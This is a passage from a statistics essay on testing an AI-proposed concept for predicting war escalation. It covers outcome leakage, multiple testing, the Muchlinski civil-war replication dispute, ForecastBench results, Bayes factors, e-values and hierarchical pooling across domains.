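Every remedy uses up cases, and some protect less than they seem to. Outcomes can leak into the flags if the AI or the analysts recognise a crisis and remember how it ended. They can also leak into the concept itself if the AI shaped the idea of hollow backing to fit wars it had read about.

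| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Use only crises that begin after the AI's release | The concept and the flags | All earlier crises, leaving about five new ones a year |
| Disguise names, places and dates | The flags only | Every crisis that the AI or the analysts still recognise |
| Use crises known only from obscure archives | Both, if the AI has not read about them | Weeks of work per crisis, and most of the wars |
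| Form the concept on early crises and test it on later ones | A concept from a statistical model that saw only the early ones | The crises used to form it |
| Form it on some rivalries and test it on others | The same, and also against links between crises | Whole rivalries at a time |

Waiting for new crises is the safest remedy but also the slowest. Testing hollow backing this way would take more than ten years. If a newer AI revises the concept, the wait starts again, because the newer model's training data covers crises that the older model's did not.

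Disguising the case files keeps more cases in the test, but crises the AI still recognises have to be dropped, and these are often the ones that escalated, which are already scarce. Suppose a test has 52 crises, 10 of which escalated, and the AI recognises seven of those 10 and 30% of the rest. Dropping the recognised crises leaves only three that escalated and about 29 that did not. Finding out which crises the AI recognises is also hard, since the experiment on simulated ignorance found that models can use knowledge they never mention. One check is to remove all the evidence about alliances from the disguised files and ask the AI for forecasts again. If it still beats the rival forecast by a wide margin, it probably recognises the crises.

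Few people wrote about obscure crises, often because little happened, so their outcomes are easier to keep secret. A test on these crises may include hardly any events, and its result may not apply to the crises that governments care about. Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when the test cases differ from the cases that the claim is about.

Splitting by date is the standard protection for statistical models, which are trained only on the data that researchers give them. It doesn't protect a test of a language model whose training text covers both periods. Splitting by rivalry keeps a model from scoring well because it learned that two particular states often fight. In the earlier example of 40 crises from eight rivalries, putting half the rivalries in the test leaves 20 crises, which carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

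### The random forest that seemed to predict civil war

Researchers can leak outcomes into a test even when they don't use an AI that has read history. In 2016 David Muchlinski and three colleagues published an influential article on predicting civil war with a random forest of decision trees. Their data had 7,140 country-years, and a civil war broke out in 116 of them (Wang 2018, *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*). They reported an AUC of 0.91 for the random forest, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for three well-known logistic regressions. They also reported that the random forest predicted nine of 20 outbreaks in newer data from Africa, while the logistic regressions predicted none.

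The dispute began with *cross-validation*, in which a researcher fits a model on all but one part of the data, tests it on that part, and repeats this for each part. Researchers use cross-validation either to choose a model's settings or to estimate how well the model will predict new cases. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, found that Muchlinski's team had used one cross-validation for both purposes. The settings that score best do so partly because they happen to suit the test parts, so their score overestimates how well the model will predict new cases. The posted analysis inflated the score further by testing the chosen model on the data used to train it.

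Neunhoeffer and Sternberg simulated 2,000 cases, 5% of them events, with 90 predictors that were pure noise. Correct procedures gave scores close to guessing. When they tuned a random forest and scored it on its own training data, the noise seemed to predict the events, but the same model did no better than guessing on new cases.

They then trained the civil-war model on the years 1945 to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000. They measured its performance by *PR-AUC*, which is roughly the average share of warnings that are correct as a model issues more of them. Random guessing scores about the base rate, which was 1.6%, or 0.016, in the full data. The model scored 0.43 under the flawed procedure and 0.07 on the later years. So it probably had some predictive power, but far less than it first appeared to have.

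Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found that the posted code for the African test randomly drew 737 of the model's predictions for the old data and compared them with the outcomes in the new data, so a prediction for one country could be matched with a war in another. Heuberger (2018) checked the code line by line for the journal and confirmed this in *Insufficiencies in Data Material*. He also could not trace the article's main table, because the file that supposedly produced it had 737 rows and no country names.

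Wang independently noticed that the area under the published curve (AUC) was 0.97, although the text gave 0.91. The curve came from a model that had been trained on every case it was predicting. Wang also found that the random forest's average forecast was 33.6%, about 20 times the true rate. The posted code trained each tree on a sample with a far higher share of outbreaks than the real data, which causes the kind of distortion in probabilities that King and Zeng's correction is meant to fix. Wang still concluded that the random forest beat logistic regression, and reported that *boosted trees*, which build each tree to improve on the ones before, did even better, with an AUC of 0.94.

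The original team admitted two significant errors in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2018). The published figures were wrong, and a team member had posted the wrong code and data for the African test and later lost parts of the originals. The team rebuilt the test from scratch, got results similar to those in the article, and stood by their conclusions, but a rebuilt test cannot show what the original one did. They also objected that 1989 was a bad year to split the data, because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars. That may explain part of the fall to 0.07, but anyone forecasting civil wars in 1990 would have faced the same change.

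The journal had checked the code before publication and missed the errors, as its editor recounts in Gill (2018), *Adventures in Replication*.

In the preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) reported an error that the critics had also missed. Muchlinski's team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information from the test cases had reached the model. Wang had reused filled-in data with the same kind of problem. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this, the advantage of Wang's complex models over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. They checked 12 papers on civil-war prediction and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models were better. Another of the papers reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test with only 11 outbreaks, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval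 of 0.66 to 0.95 for it.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have caught the leakage they found in those four papers by reading the papers alone. The safest way to test a concept is to have someone else keep the outcomes, as the organisers of modelling competitions do, and release them only after the concept's author has handed over every flag.

### The best of a thousand worthless concepts

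Searching among concepts inflates scores for the same reason as searching among settings. Suppose an AI tries 1,000 worthless concepts on 10 balanced cases, where guessing is right half the time. Each concept has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all 10 right. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 62%

An AI that reports only its best concept will therefore usually report one with a perfect record. With 20 cases, a perfect record is unlikely, but there is still a 72% chance that at least one of the 1,000 concepts gets 17 or more right.

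To find out how many successes in a row would be convincing, let K be the number of concepts tried, n the number of cases and α the acceptable chance of a false pass. The chance that any given worthless concept gets n cases right is (1/2)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of K does is at most K × (1/2)ⁿ. Keeping this below α requires

n ≥ log₂(K/α)

With α at 5%, the number of straight successes needed is:

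| Concepts tried | Straight successes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 |

If a concept is right every time, trying ten times as many concepts adds only three or four cases to the number a test needs. Few real concepts are that accurate. For analysts who are right 70% of the time, a test with 80% power needs 37 pairs if they try one concept and roughly 140 if they pick the best of 1,000. For hollow backing, the number of crises required by the planning formula for rare events rises from 44 to about 160, or more than 30 years' worth.

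These figures use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 concepts, each needs a p-value below 0.00005 instead of 0.05. When there are few events, even the best possible result can miss that threshold. In the earlier test with 50 cases, five wars and 10 flags, catching all five wars gives a p-value of 0.00012, which is strong evidence for a single concept but not enough for the best of 1,000.

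The correction is stricter than necessary when the concepts are alike. A thousand rewordings of "hollow backing" would flag mostly the same crises, so at least one of them is much less likely to succeed by luck than if the 1,000 concepts were unrelated.

A milder alternative limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of worthless concepts among those that pass. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the K concepts' p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.05/K, the second with 2 × 0.05/K, and so on. The last concept whose p-value is below its threshold passes, along with every concept before it in the ranking. Suppose five concepts have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass, whereas only the first would pass under Bonferroni.

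The milder rule suits a researcher drawing up a shortlist for further testing, who can tolerate a few false positives. A government deciding whether to rely on one concept needs the stricter rule, because it cares whether that concept predicts, not how good a list is on average.

### When nobody knows how many concepts the AI tried

Both corrections need K, but the tester may not be able to see an AI's search. The AI may consider hundreds of ideas before it proposes hollow backing. Its training also gave it a rough sense of which ideas fit the history it read, so it can discard a bad one without running any test the tester could count. Human scholars do this too, but more slowly.

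The best solution is for the AI to search on old crises, pick one concept and have it tested once on new ones. A worthless concept then has at most a 5% chance of passing, whether the AI tried ten ideas or ten million, so K no longer matters. Five straight successes on balanced new cases are enough to pass. If the AI submits three finalists, the threshold for each falls to 1.7%. If a concept fails and the AI revises it, the same cases can't be used for a new final test, because their outcomes shaped the revision.

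An author can prove that the claim and the flags came before the outcomes by registering them in a public archive that dates each entry. The author deposits the full claim before the outcomes exist, then adds each flag as the analysts make it. If the claim has to stay secret, the author can publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered a word. But an author could register 1,000 concepts and later advertise only the one that worked, so the archive has to show everything the author registered, including the failures.

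If no new cases are available, the tester can run the AI's search in a system that logs every candidate the AI compares with outcomes. The log gives only a minimum for K, because it omits ideas the AI rejected without recording.

Another approach is to count the concepts the AI *could* have proposed. Suppose it must choose from a fixed list of 200 yes-or-no indicators, such as "an ally cancelled a joint exercise". It could form 200 concepts from one indicator, 19,900 from two and about 1.3 million from three. By the formula above, concepts of these three sizes need 12, 19 and 25 straight successes. The requirement rises with complexity because more complicated concepts offer more chances to fit by luck, and the method works however the AI searched. It is far too harsh for concepts written in ordinary prose, though. English text contains very roughly one bit of information per letter, so a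 100-letter definition would need more than 100 straight successes.

### The 527 entries on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which scores AI forecasters on future events, shows how multiple testing affects a leaderboard. In July 2026, the institute that runs it wrote in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that a system from Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. These questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the institute considers them the better test of human-like judgment. It cautioned that the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024 and that the evidence supported parity more than an AI lead.

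*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that improving models were being compared with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024, made largely without teamwork or updating. It also pointed out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

ForecastBench's own baseline models scored much higher when they were given those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that they scored 51.5 on the benchmark's index without the price, barely above the 50 that always answering 50% would score. With the price they scored 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

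Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction for the false discovery rate, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Cassi had the strongest evidence of beating the market, with a p-value of 0.004, followed by the superforecasters' median at 0.017. Either result would be significant if it were the only test. With 527 tests, however, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure treats a p-value of 0.004 as significant only if at least 43 entries qualify together, and only three entries had p-values below 0.05 for beating the market.

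Forecasts were scored against the price on the day they were due, but participants had been shown a price from ten days earlier. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, which made the comparison harder. Some entries that failed might have beaten the earlier price.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be tested individually because other people had named them three weeks before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. Their p-value is below 0.025, the Bonferroni threshold for two tests, though it is based on only 57 questions.

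The argument is weaker for Cassi. The institute singled it out because it had already ranked highly, and many of the outcomes behind that ranking were also in Dominus's analysis. Naming a forecaster or a concept in advance removes the need for a correction only if whoever named it had not seen the results. Dominus counted 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market before any correction. If we treat Cassi as the best of those 90, its Bonferroni-corrected p-value is 0.36. A fair single test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

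## Add up the evidence case by case with Bayes' rule

After fixing the concept and sealing off the outcomes, the tester can start scoring. Instead of waiting a decade for the full set of crises, the tester can use Bayes' rule to keep a running total:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The odds that the concept is real are called the prior odds before the test and the posterior odds after it. The *Bayes factor* is the likelihood ratio of all the data together. When the cases are independent, it is the product of their individual likelihood ratios.

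Suppose a concept gives flagged crises a 60% chance of escalating, while the rival forecast gives every crisis the base rate of 20%. Each flagged crisis that escalates multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each one that stays quiet multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. With prior odds of 1 to 10, six flagged crises might go like this:

| Flagged crisis | Outcome | Odds multiplied by | Odds that the concept is real | Probability |
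|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.10 | 9% |
| 1 | Escalated | 3 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 2 | Quiet | 0.5 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 3 | Escalated | 3 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 4 | Escalated | 3 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 5 | Quiet | 0.5 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 6 | Escalated | 3 | 2.03 | 67% |

The Bayes factor is 3⁴ × 0.5², or about 20, and the order of the cases doesn't affect it. A better rival forecast would make it smaller. If persistence gave one of the crises that escalated a 35% chance of doing so, that escalation would multiply the odds by 1.7 instead of 3.

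Unflagged crises are evidence too. If analysts flag a quarter of crises and 20% of all crises escalate, the concept implies that 6.7% of the unflagged ones will. Each unflagged crisis that doesn't escalate then multiplies the odds in favor of the concept by 1.17, and each one that does divides them by 3.

Multiplying Bayes factors across cases overstates the evidence when the cases are not independent. A rough correction is to divide the logarithm of the combined Bayes factor by the design effect. With a design effect of 2.2, as in the earlier example of eight rivalries, a Bayes factor of 20 falls to about 4.

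### How much evidence each case brings

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to work out how many cases a given Bayes factor will take. If the concept's probabilities are right, the average log likelihood ratio per flagged case is

D = p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

where p is the concept's probability and b is the rival's. Statisticians call D the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* and measure it in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. For 60% against 20%, it is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 = 0.38 nats. A Bayes factor of 20 is 3.0 nats, so it takes about eight flagged cases.

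Each case provides far less evidence when the event is rare. Suppose a concept flags pairs of states whose risk of war is 3% a year instead of 1%. Each war still multiplies the odds by 3, but each quiet year multiplies them by only 0.98, and D is 0.013 nats. Reaching a Bayes factor of 20 then takes about 230 flagged case-years, including about seven wars. If the concept flags ten pairs at a time, that takes about 23 years.

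If hollow backing works as originally claimed, with a probability of 50% for flagged crises and 10% for the rest, each flagged crisis adds an average of 0.22 nats of evidence and each unflagged one adds 0.04. Reaching a Bayes factor of 20 then takes about 36 crises, compared with the 52 needed for Fisher's test. But 36 is only an average, and this calculation treats the base rate as known, which Fisher's test does not.

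Actual results vary widely around these averages. In the example with 60% and 20%, if the concept is exactly right, eight flagged crises will produce a Bayes factor of at least 20 only 59% of the time. About 17% of the time, three or fewer will escalate and the evidence will count against the concept, though only slightly if the number is three. If the concept is worthless, the Bayes factor will still reach 20 about 1% of the time. Luck matters just as much for the rarer risk, where seven wars in 230 case-years give a Bayes factor of 23 but five give only 2.5.

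### How sceptical to be at the start

Stefan, Gronau and colleagues (2019), in *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior*, reproduce a common scale on which a Bayes factor between 10 and 30 is "strong" evidence. Whether strong evidence makes a concept believable depends on how believable it was before:

| Prior odds | Probability after a Bayes factor of 20 | Bayes factor needed for 95% | Flagged crises needed on average |
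|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 95% | 19 | 8 |
| 1:10 | 67% | 190 | 14 |
| 1:100 | 17% | 1,900 | 20 |
| 1:1,000 | 2% | 19,000 | 26 |

Starting odds of 1 to 10 might suit a concept that several historians had proposed independently for good theoretical reasons. Odds of 1 to 1,000 are more sensible for a concept that an AI found by searching. If the AI compared 1,000 candidates and the tester expects about one of them to be real, each candidate starts at roughly those odds.

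The crises the AI searched can raise the winning candidate's odds before the test begins. If the candidate had a Bayes factor of 100 on those crises, it starts the test at odds of about 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 1,000. But if the AI already knew how the crises ended, that factor means little and the odds should stay near 1 to 1,000.

Nobody can work out the prior precisely. The tester can publish the Bayes factor and let readers apply their own odds, or show the conclusion for several priors, as in the table. The number of cases needed depends only weakly on the prior. Lowering the prior odds tenfold adds about six flagged crises in this example, although it adds 175 case-years when the risk is 3% against 1%. A hierarchical model can also help to set the prior, using data on how similar concepts have done in other domains.

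### Vague claims and overconfident ones

A concept's defenders may prefer to say only that flagged cases are "more likely" to end in war. To calculate a Bayes factor for that claim, the tester has to spread probability over all the levels of risk the claim allows and average the likelihood across them, including many that fit the data badly.

Take the seven wars in 230 case-years again, with a rival forecast of 1% a year:

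| Claimed yearly risk of war in flagged cases | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23 |
| Anything from 1% to 10%, all equally likely | 7 |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 0.7 |

The evidence favors the rival over the vaguest claim, even though wars were three times as frequent as the rival predicted and the one-sided p-value is 0.009. This is because the vaguest claim assigns nine-tenths of its probability to yearly risks above 10%, which the data practically rule out.

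Predicting a single precise rate is also risky. If a concept predicts that 60% of flagged crises will escalate and the true rate is 35%, each flagged crisis changes the log Bayes factor by an average of −0.07 nats. The Bayes factor will sink towards zero even though flagged crises are more likely to escalate than the base rate implies. This happens whenever the true rate is below about 39%. As a compromise, the tester can divide the prediction between a few values. With half the weight on 60% and half on 35%, the Bayes factor is the average of the Bayes factors for the two rates. For the six crises above, it falls from 20 to 13, but the result no longer depends on a single guess.

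### Planning with Bayes factors

Bayes factor design analysis is the equivalent of a power calculation for studies that use Bayes factors instead of p-values. *Bayes factor design analysis* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, describes three designs: one with a fixed number of cases, one that adds cases until the evidence is strong, and one that adds cases until the evidence is strong or the number of cases reaches a maximum. Stefan and colleagues explain that the researcher simulates the design many times and counts how often the Bayes factor passes a threshold in the right or wrong direction.

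For yes-or-no outcomes, the tester can skip the simulation. Kelter and Pawel (2025), in *Bayesian Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors in the Binomial Setting*, find how many events would push the Bayes factor past the threshold, then calculate the probability of seeing at least that many. They repeat this for different sample sizes until the probability is high enough. Suppose 60% of flagged crises escalate if the concept is right and 20% if it is wrong. With a threshold of 20, the tester needs at least 16 flagged crises for 80% power. At least eight of the 16 must escalate to pass the threshold, and the probability of that is 86% if the concept is right.

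Kelter and Pawel separate the *analysis prior*, which the tester uses to calculate the Bayes factor, from the *design prior*, which describes what the tester actually expects. Suppose the claim is still 60%, but the tester thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. The chance that 16 flagged crises produce a Bayes factor of at least 20 then drops from 86% to 57%.

Checking the Bayes factor after every case saves a lot of time. The table below compares checking once, after 16 flagged crises, with checking after each one and stopping as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 20 or falls to 1/20, or after 16 crises if it does neither. The figures come from counting every possible sequence of outcomes.

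| | One look after 16 | A look after every flagged crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Real concept reaches 20 | 86% | 89% |
| Real concept falls to 1/20 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Worthless concept reaches 20 | 0.7% | 3% |
| Worthless concept falls to 1/20 | 80% | 87% |
| Average flagged crises used if the concept is real | 16 | 7.7 |
| Average flagged crises used if it is worthless | 16 | 8.6 |

If analysts flag a quarter of crises, the average wait falls from about 13 years to between six and seven, but misleading results become more common in both directions. The procedure is essentially the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in the 1940s (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*).

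Pawel and Held (2026), in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, give a quick way to calculate such plans for many other kinds of data. Their method gives the chances of correct and misleading evidence and the expected sample size, again without simulation. It assumes approximately normal test statistics, which is doubtful with only a handful of wars, so an exact count is safer there. They also show that an early look can mislead. In one simulated study of a real effect, the Bayes factor favoured "no effect" by more than 3 to 1 after about 20 observations, then favoured the effect by more than 10 to 1 soon after 50.

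### A bet against the rival forecast

A running total can also be read as winnings. Suppose the tester has $1 to bet on a flagged crisis at the rival's odds. Under the rival, the chance of escalation is 20%, so a fair bookmaker pays $5 for each dollar bet on "escalates" and $1.25 for each dollar bet on "stays quiet". Under the concept, the chance is 60%, so the tester bets 60 cents on "escalates" and 40 cents on "stays quiet". The tester ends up with 0.6 × $5 = $3 if the crisis escalates and 0.4 × $1.25 = 50 cents if it stays quiet, which matches the earlier factors of 3 and 0.5.

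If the rival's 20% is right, the tester will have 0.2 × $3 + 0.8 × $0.50 = $1 on average, so the bet makes no money on average. An *e-value* is the payoff of any such bet, meaning a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, construct e-values for comparing forecasts of yes-or-no events. They prove that if the new forecast's probabilities are right, money grows fastest when it is staked in proportion to them.

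The tester then bets the whole total on the next flagged crisis, and so on. If the rival is right, the chance that the total *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20 (*Ville's inequality*), because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average. A tester who stopped at $20 and got there more than 5% of the time would end with more than the starting $1 on average.

This guarantee holds no matter when or why the tester stops. The tester can check after every crisis, stop when the money runs out, or carry on for another five years because the result looks promising. Ordinary p-values don't allow this. In one of Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, adding three early looks to a standard test at the 5% level raised its false alarm rate to 12%.

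A large total is evidence against the rival, but not necessarily for the concept. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, give the example of compressing the output of a random number generator with a zip program. If the file shrinks a lot, the output was not random, but that doesn't show that the zip program describes how the numbers arose. Similarly, if the chance of escalation doubled to 40% for every crisis, bets on the flagged ones would slowly make money even if the flag meant nothing. Betting on the unflagged crises as well prevents this, because the concept puts their chance of escalation at only 6.7%, and those bets would lose heavily.

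Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is also strict, because it requires the old forecast to be at least as good as the new one *every* time. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, object that rejecting it shows only that the new forecast was better at some point. They test which forecaster is better on average, but this can take a lot of data. When they compared the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games, the Las Vegas odds were ahead by more than the 95% margin of error only from about the 10,000th game.

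### When outcomes arrive late

Multiplying the bets is safe only if each one resolves before the next begins, or if their outcomes are independent. A claim about hollow backing takes up to 12 months to resolve, so several crises may be open at once. Suppose two flagged crises are part of the same regional conflict and always end the same way. If the rival's forecast of 20% is right for each, the total has a 20% chance of being multiplied by 9 and an 80% chance of being multiplied by 0.25. The tester's money then doubles on average, even though the tester is betting against a correct forecast.

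Averaging the two payoffs instead of multiplying them solves this, because the average of two fair bets is always fair. Henzi and Ziegel assign the cases in turn to separate streams, so that each case resolves before the next one in its stream begins. They multiply the payoffs within each stream and then average the results across streams.

A tester who stops early must also account for bets that are still open. Henzi and Ziegel assume that these will lose. An open bet on a flagged crisis can at worst halve its stream's value, so the tester stops when the average reaches 40 instead of 20. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes another method, which averages the highest value each stream has reached and multiplies the threshold of 20 by e × ln(h), where h is the number of streams. The threshold becomes 38 with two streams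 and 87 with five.

The larger drawback is that the totals from separate streams are not multiplied together. With two streams, 16 flagged crises typically produce a total only about as large as eight would in a single stream. A shorter forecast window therefore helps, because fewer crises overlap.

### What flexibility costs

Researchers who know exactly when they will look at the data can do better than an e-value by using a *group sequential design*, which fixes the looks in advance and sets a strict threshold for each. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a treatment trial with 20 evenly spaced looks and set each method to a false alarm rate of 2.5%. The group sequential design detected the effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the e-value and 68.8% for a Bayesian rule with a suitably strict threshold. The e-value did better than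 the group sequential design when they monitored the trial continuously.

Checking the evidence after every case loses less power in the crisis example. It detects the real concept 89% of the time, while an ordinary binomial test at the 5% level, used once after 16 flagged crises, would detect it 94% of the time. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for finishing in about half the time and being free to stop whenever necessary.

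### The dispute over watching a Bayes factor

In the crisis example, the Bayes factor and the e-value are the same number, so the tester can check it after each case and stop at any point. Researchers disagree about whether testers can do this with Bayes factors in general, partly because the two sides mean different things by "error".

Suppose testers use the case-by-case plan above on 100 real concepts and 1,000 worthless ones. About 89 of the real concepts and 32 of the worthless ones will pass by reaching a Bayes factor of 20. A *frequentist's* error rate is the share of worthless concepts that pass, which is 3%. A *Bayesian* calculates the share of passing concepts that are worthless, which is 26%. With 100,000 worthless concepts, the frequentist's error rate would still be 3%, but 97% of the concepts that passed would be worthless.

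The argument for letting researchers check the odds at any time, and stop when they like, depends on reading the odds in the Bayesian sense, as the probability that an effect is real relative to the probability that it is absent. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder ran 40,000 simulated experiments, half with an effect and half without, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the ratio of real to absent effects matched those odds. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) proves that this holds for any stopping rule that doesn't depend on future data, provided the researcher uses all the data collected before stopping.

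De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, reply that the argument assumes effects occur as often as the prior implies. Many researchers use default priors they don't believe. The prior behind the Jeffreys interval, for example, treats a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% as about ten times as likely as a rate within one point of 50%. When de Heide and Grünwald offered several Bayesians a bet that this prior made favourable, most refused. In simulations with default priors and specific, plausible effects, the stated odds were reasonably accurate when the sample size was fixed, but not when the researcher could stop at will.

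The frequentist guarantee holds if the null hypothesis gives each outcome one definite probability and the prior does not depend on the sample size, but it can fail if the null leaves something unknown, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026). Suppose the tester thinks the base rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The average is 20%, so the first flagged crisis still multiplies the odds by 3 or 0.5. If the flag is worthless and the true rate is 30%, that factor averages 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 the guarantee allows. The chance that the combined factor ever reaches 20 is still at most 5% when averaged over both possible rates, but it could be as high as 10% if the true rate is 30%.

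Ville's inequality allows a false alarm rate of up to 33% for a Bayes factor threshold of 3 and up to 5% for a threshold of 20. Some apparent counterexamples come only from low thresholds. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) cites a simulation by John Kruschke in which researchers who watched a Bayes factor wrongly rejected a fair coin just over 20% of the time, which is within the limit for a threshold of 3.

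The dispute affects anyone who compares flagged and unflagged crises with standard software. *Safe Testing* (2019) warns that a popular default Bayes factor for two-by-two tables has a prior that depends on the planned sample size, so even a Bayesian shouldn't use it to decide when to stop collecting cases. When the base rate is uncertain, it is safer to test against its highest plausible value. If that is 30%, each flagged crisis that escalates multiplies the total by 2, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.57. The 5% guarantee then holds for any base rate up to 30%, but reaching a total of 20 takes about 16 flagged crises on average instead of eight.

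## Borrow evidence from other domains and from inside each case

A case-by-case test of hollow backing still takes years, because only about one crisis a year will show the pattern. But if governments attack when they notice that a rival's allies are only pretending to help, something similar may happen in border skirmishes, strikes, price wars and strategy games, where there are many outcomes to study. Past wars may also contain more evidence than a yes-or-no outcome, such as a memo that reveals why a government attacked. Both kinds of evidence can shorten the wait, but they are easy to overrate.

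### Pooling results from several domains

The tester first translates the concept for each domain. In a strike, hollow backing might mean that other unions publicly promise solidarity but pay nothing into the strike fund, and escalation might mean that the employer locks the workers out.

The tester then measures the flag's effect in each domain as a *log odds ratio*, the natural logarithm of the number by which the flag multiplies the odds of escalation. A log odds ratio of 0 means that the flag makes no difference, and 1 means that it multiplies the odds by 2.7. If 20% of cases escalate and analysts flag a quarter of all cases, a log odds ratio of 1 means that flagged cases have a 33% chance of escalating and the others have a 16% chance. The original claim of 50% against 10% is much stronger, with a log odds ratio of 2.2.

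Merging all the cases would treat a thousand strikes as if they were a thousand wars, while ignoring the strikes would waste whatever they have in common with wars. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise. It assumes that the true effect in each domain, θⱼ, varies around a mean μ with standard deviation τ, and that the measured effect, yⱼ, differs from the true one by sampling error, with standard error s:

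θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

yⱼ ~ Normal(θⱼ, s²)

With k domains measured equally well, the forecast for a new domain is the average of the measured effects, and its standard error is

√(τ² + (τ² + s²)/k)

The first τ² accounts for how the new domain may differ from the average, and the rest is uncertainty about the average. More cases make s smaller and more domains make k larger, but neither changes the first τ², so the standard error for a new domain cannot fall below τ.

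Suppose the tester has measured hollow backing in six domains, with a standard error of 0.3 in each. The mean log odds ratio is 1, and τ is 0.5. War is the new domain:

| Evidence from other domains | 95% interval for the log odds ratio in war |
|---|---|
| Six domains | −0.09 to 2.09 |
| Six domains, with a hundred times as many cases in each | −0.06 to 2.06 |
| Twelve domains | −0.03 to 2.03 |
| Unlimited domains | 0.02 to 1.98 |

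Having a hundred times as many cases hardly narrows the interval, because the tester already knew the effect in those six domains fairly well and is still uncertain how much war differs from them.

The borrowed evidence is still useful, because estimating the effect this precisely from crises alone would take about 90 crises, or 18 years of data. But no matter how many strikes and price wars the tester studies, they can never provide more information than about 110 crises would.

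The forecast for war can serve as the prior when the tester analyses real crises. Suppose that seven of 13 flagged crises escalate, compared with four of 39 unflagged crises. From these results alone, the tester would estimate that the flag multiplies the odds of escalation by 10, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 46. Adding the evidence from the six domains lowers the estimate to 4.3, with an interval from 1.8 to 10, because the other domains make such a large effect implausible. This correction is useful because small tests that succeed tend to exaggerate the effect.

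### How much the domains differ

All these figures assume τ is known, but the tester has to estimate it from the same six domains, which are too few to measure a spread precisely. If the results vary as much as we would expect with a τ of 0.5, a 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.2 to 1.4. At 0.2, the log odds ratio in war would probably be between 0.5 and 1.5, so the concept would almost certainly work. At 1.4, it could be anywhere from −2 to 4, and the six domains would be nearly useless as a guide. With only two domains, the interval for τ runs from zero to about 19, which includes every plausible value.

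Researchers often replace the multiplier of 1.96 in the 95% interval with a larger one from the *t distribution* to account for a poorly estimated spread. With six domains, the multiplier is 2.78, which widens the interval for war from [−0.1, 2.1] to [−0.5, 2.5].

Researchers can estimate τ better by using older concepts. Suppose they measured 30 of these, such as "the side with more recent victories is more likely to escalate", in the same six domains. If effects varied between domains by about the same amount for each concept, the interval for τ would narrow to about 0.43 to 0.59. The tester would still have to assume that hollow backing carries over between domains about as well as the older concepts did. Making that assumption seems more reasonable than guessing τ from six numbers, and anyone can check it against the next concept.

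### When the borrowed evidence conflicts with the crises

Suppose a large test on real crises gives a log odds ratio of −1, with a standard error of 0.5, so flagged crises seem less likely to escalate. The ordinary hierarchical model averages this with the forecast of 1 from the other domains, which gives about −0.1, or practically no effect. Neither source supports that conclusion, and it's more likely that war works differently from strikes.

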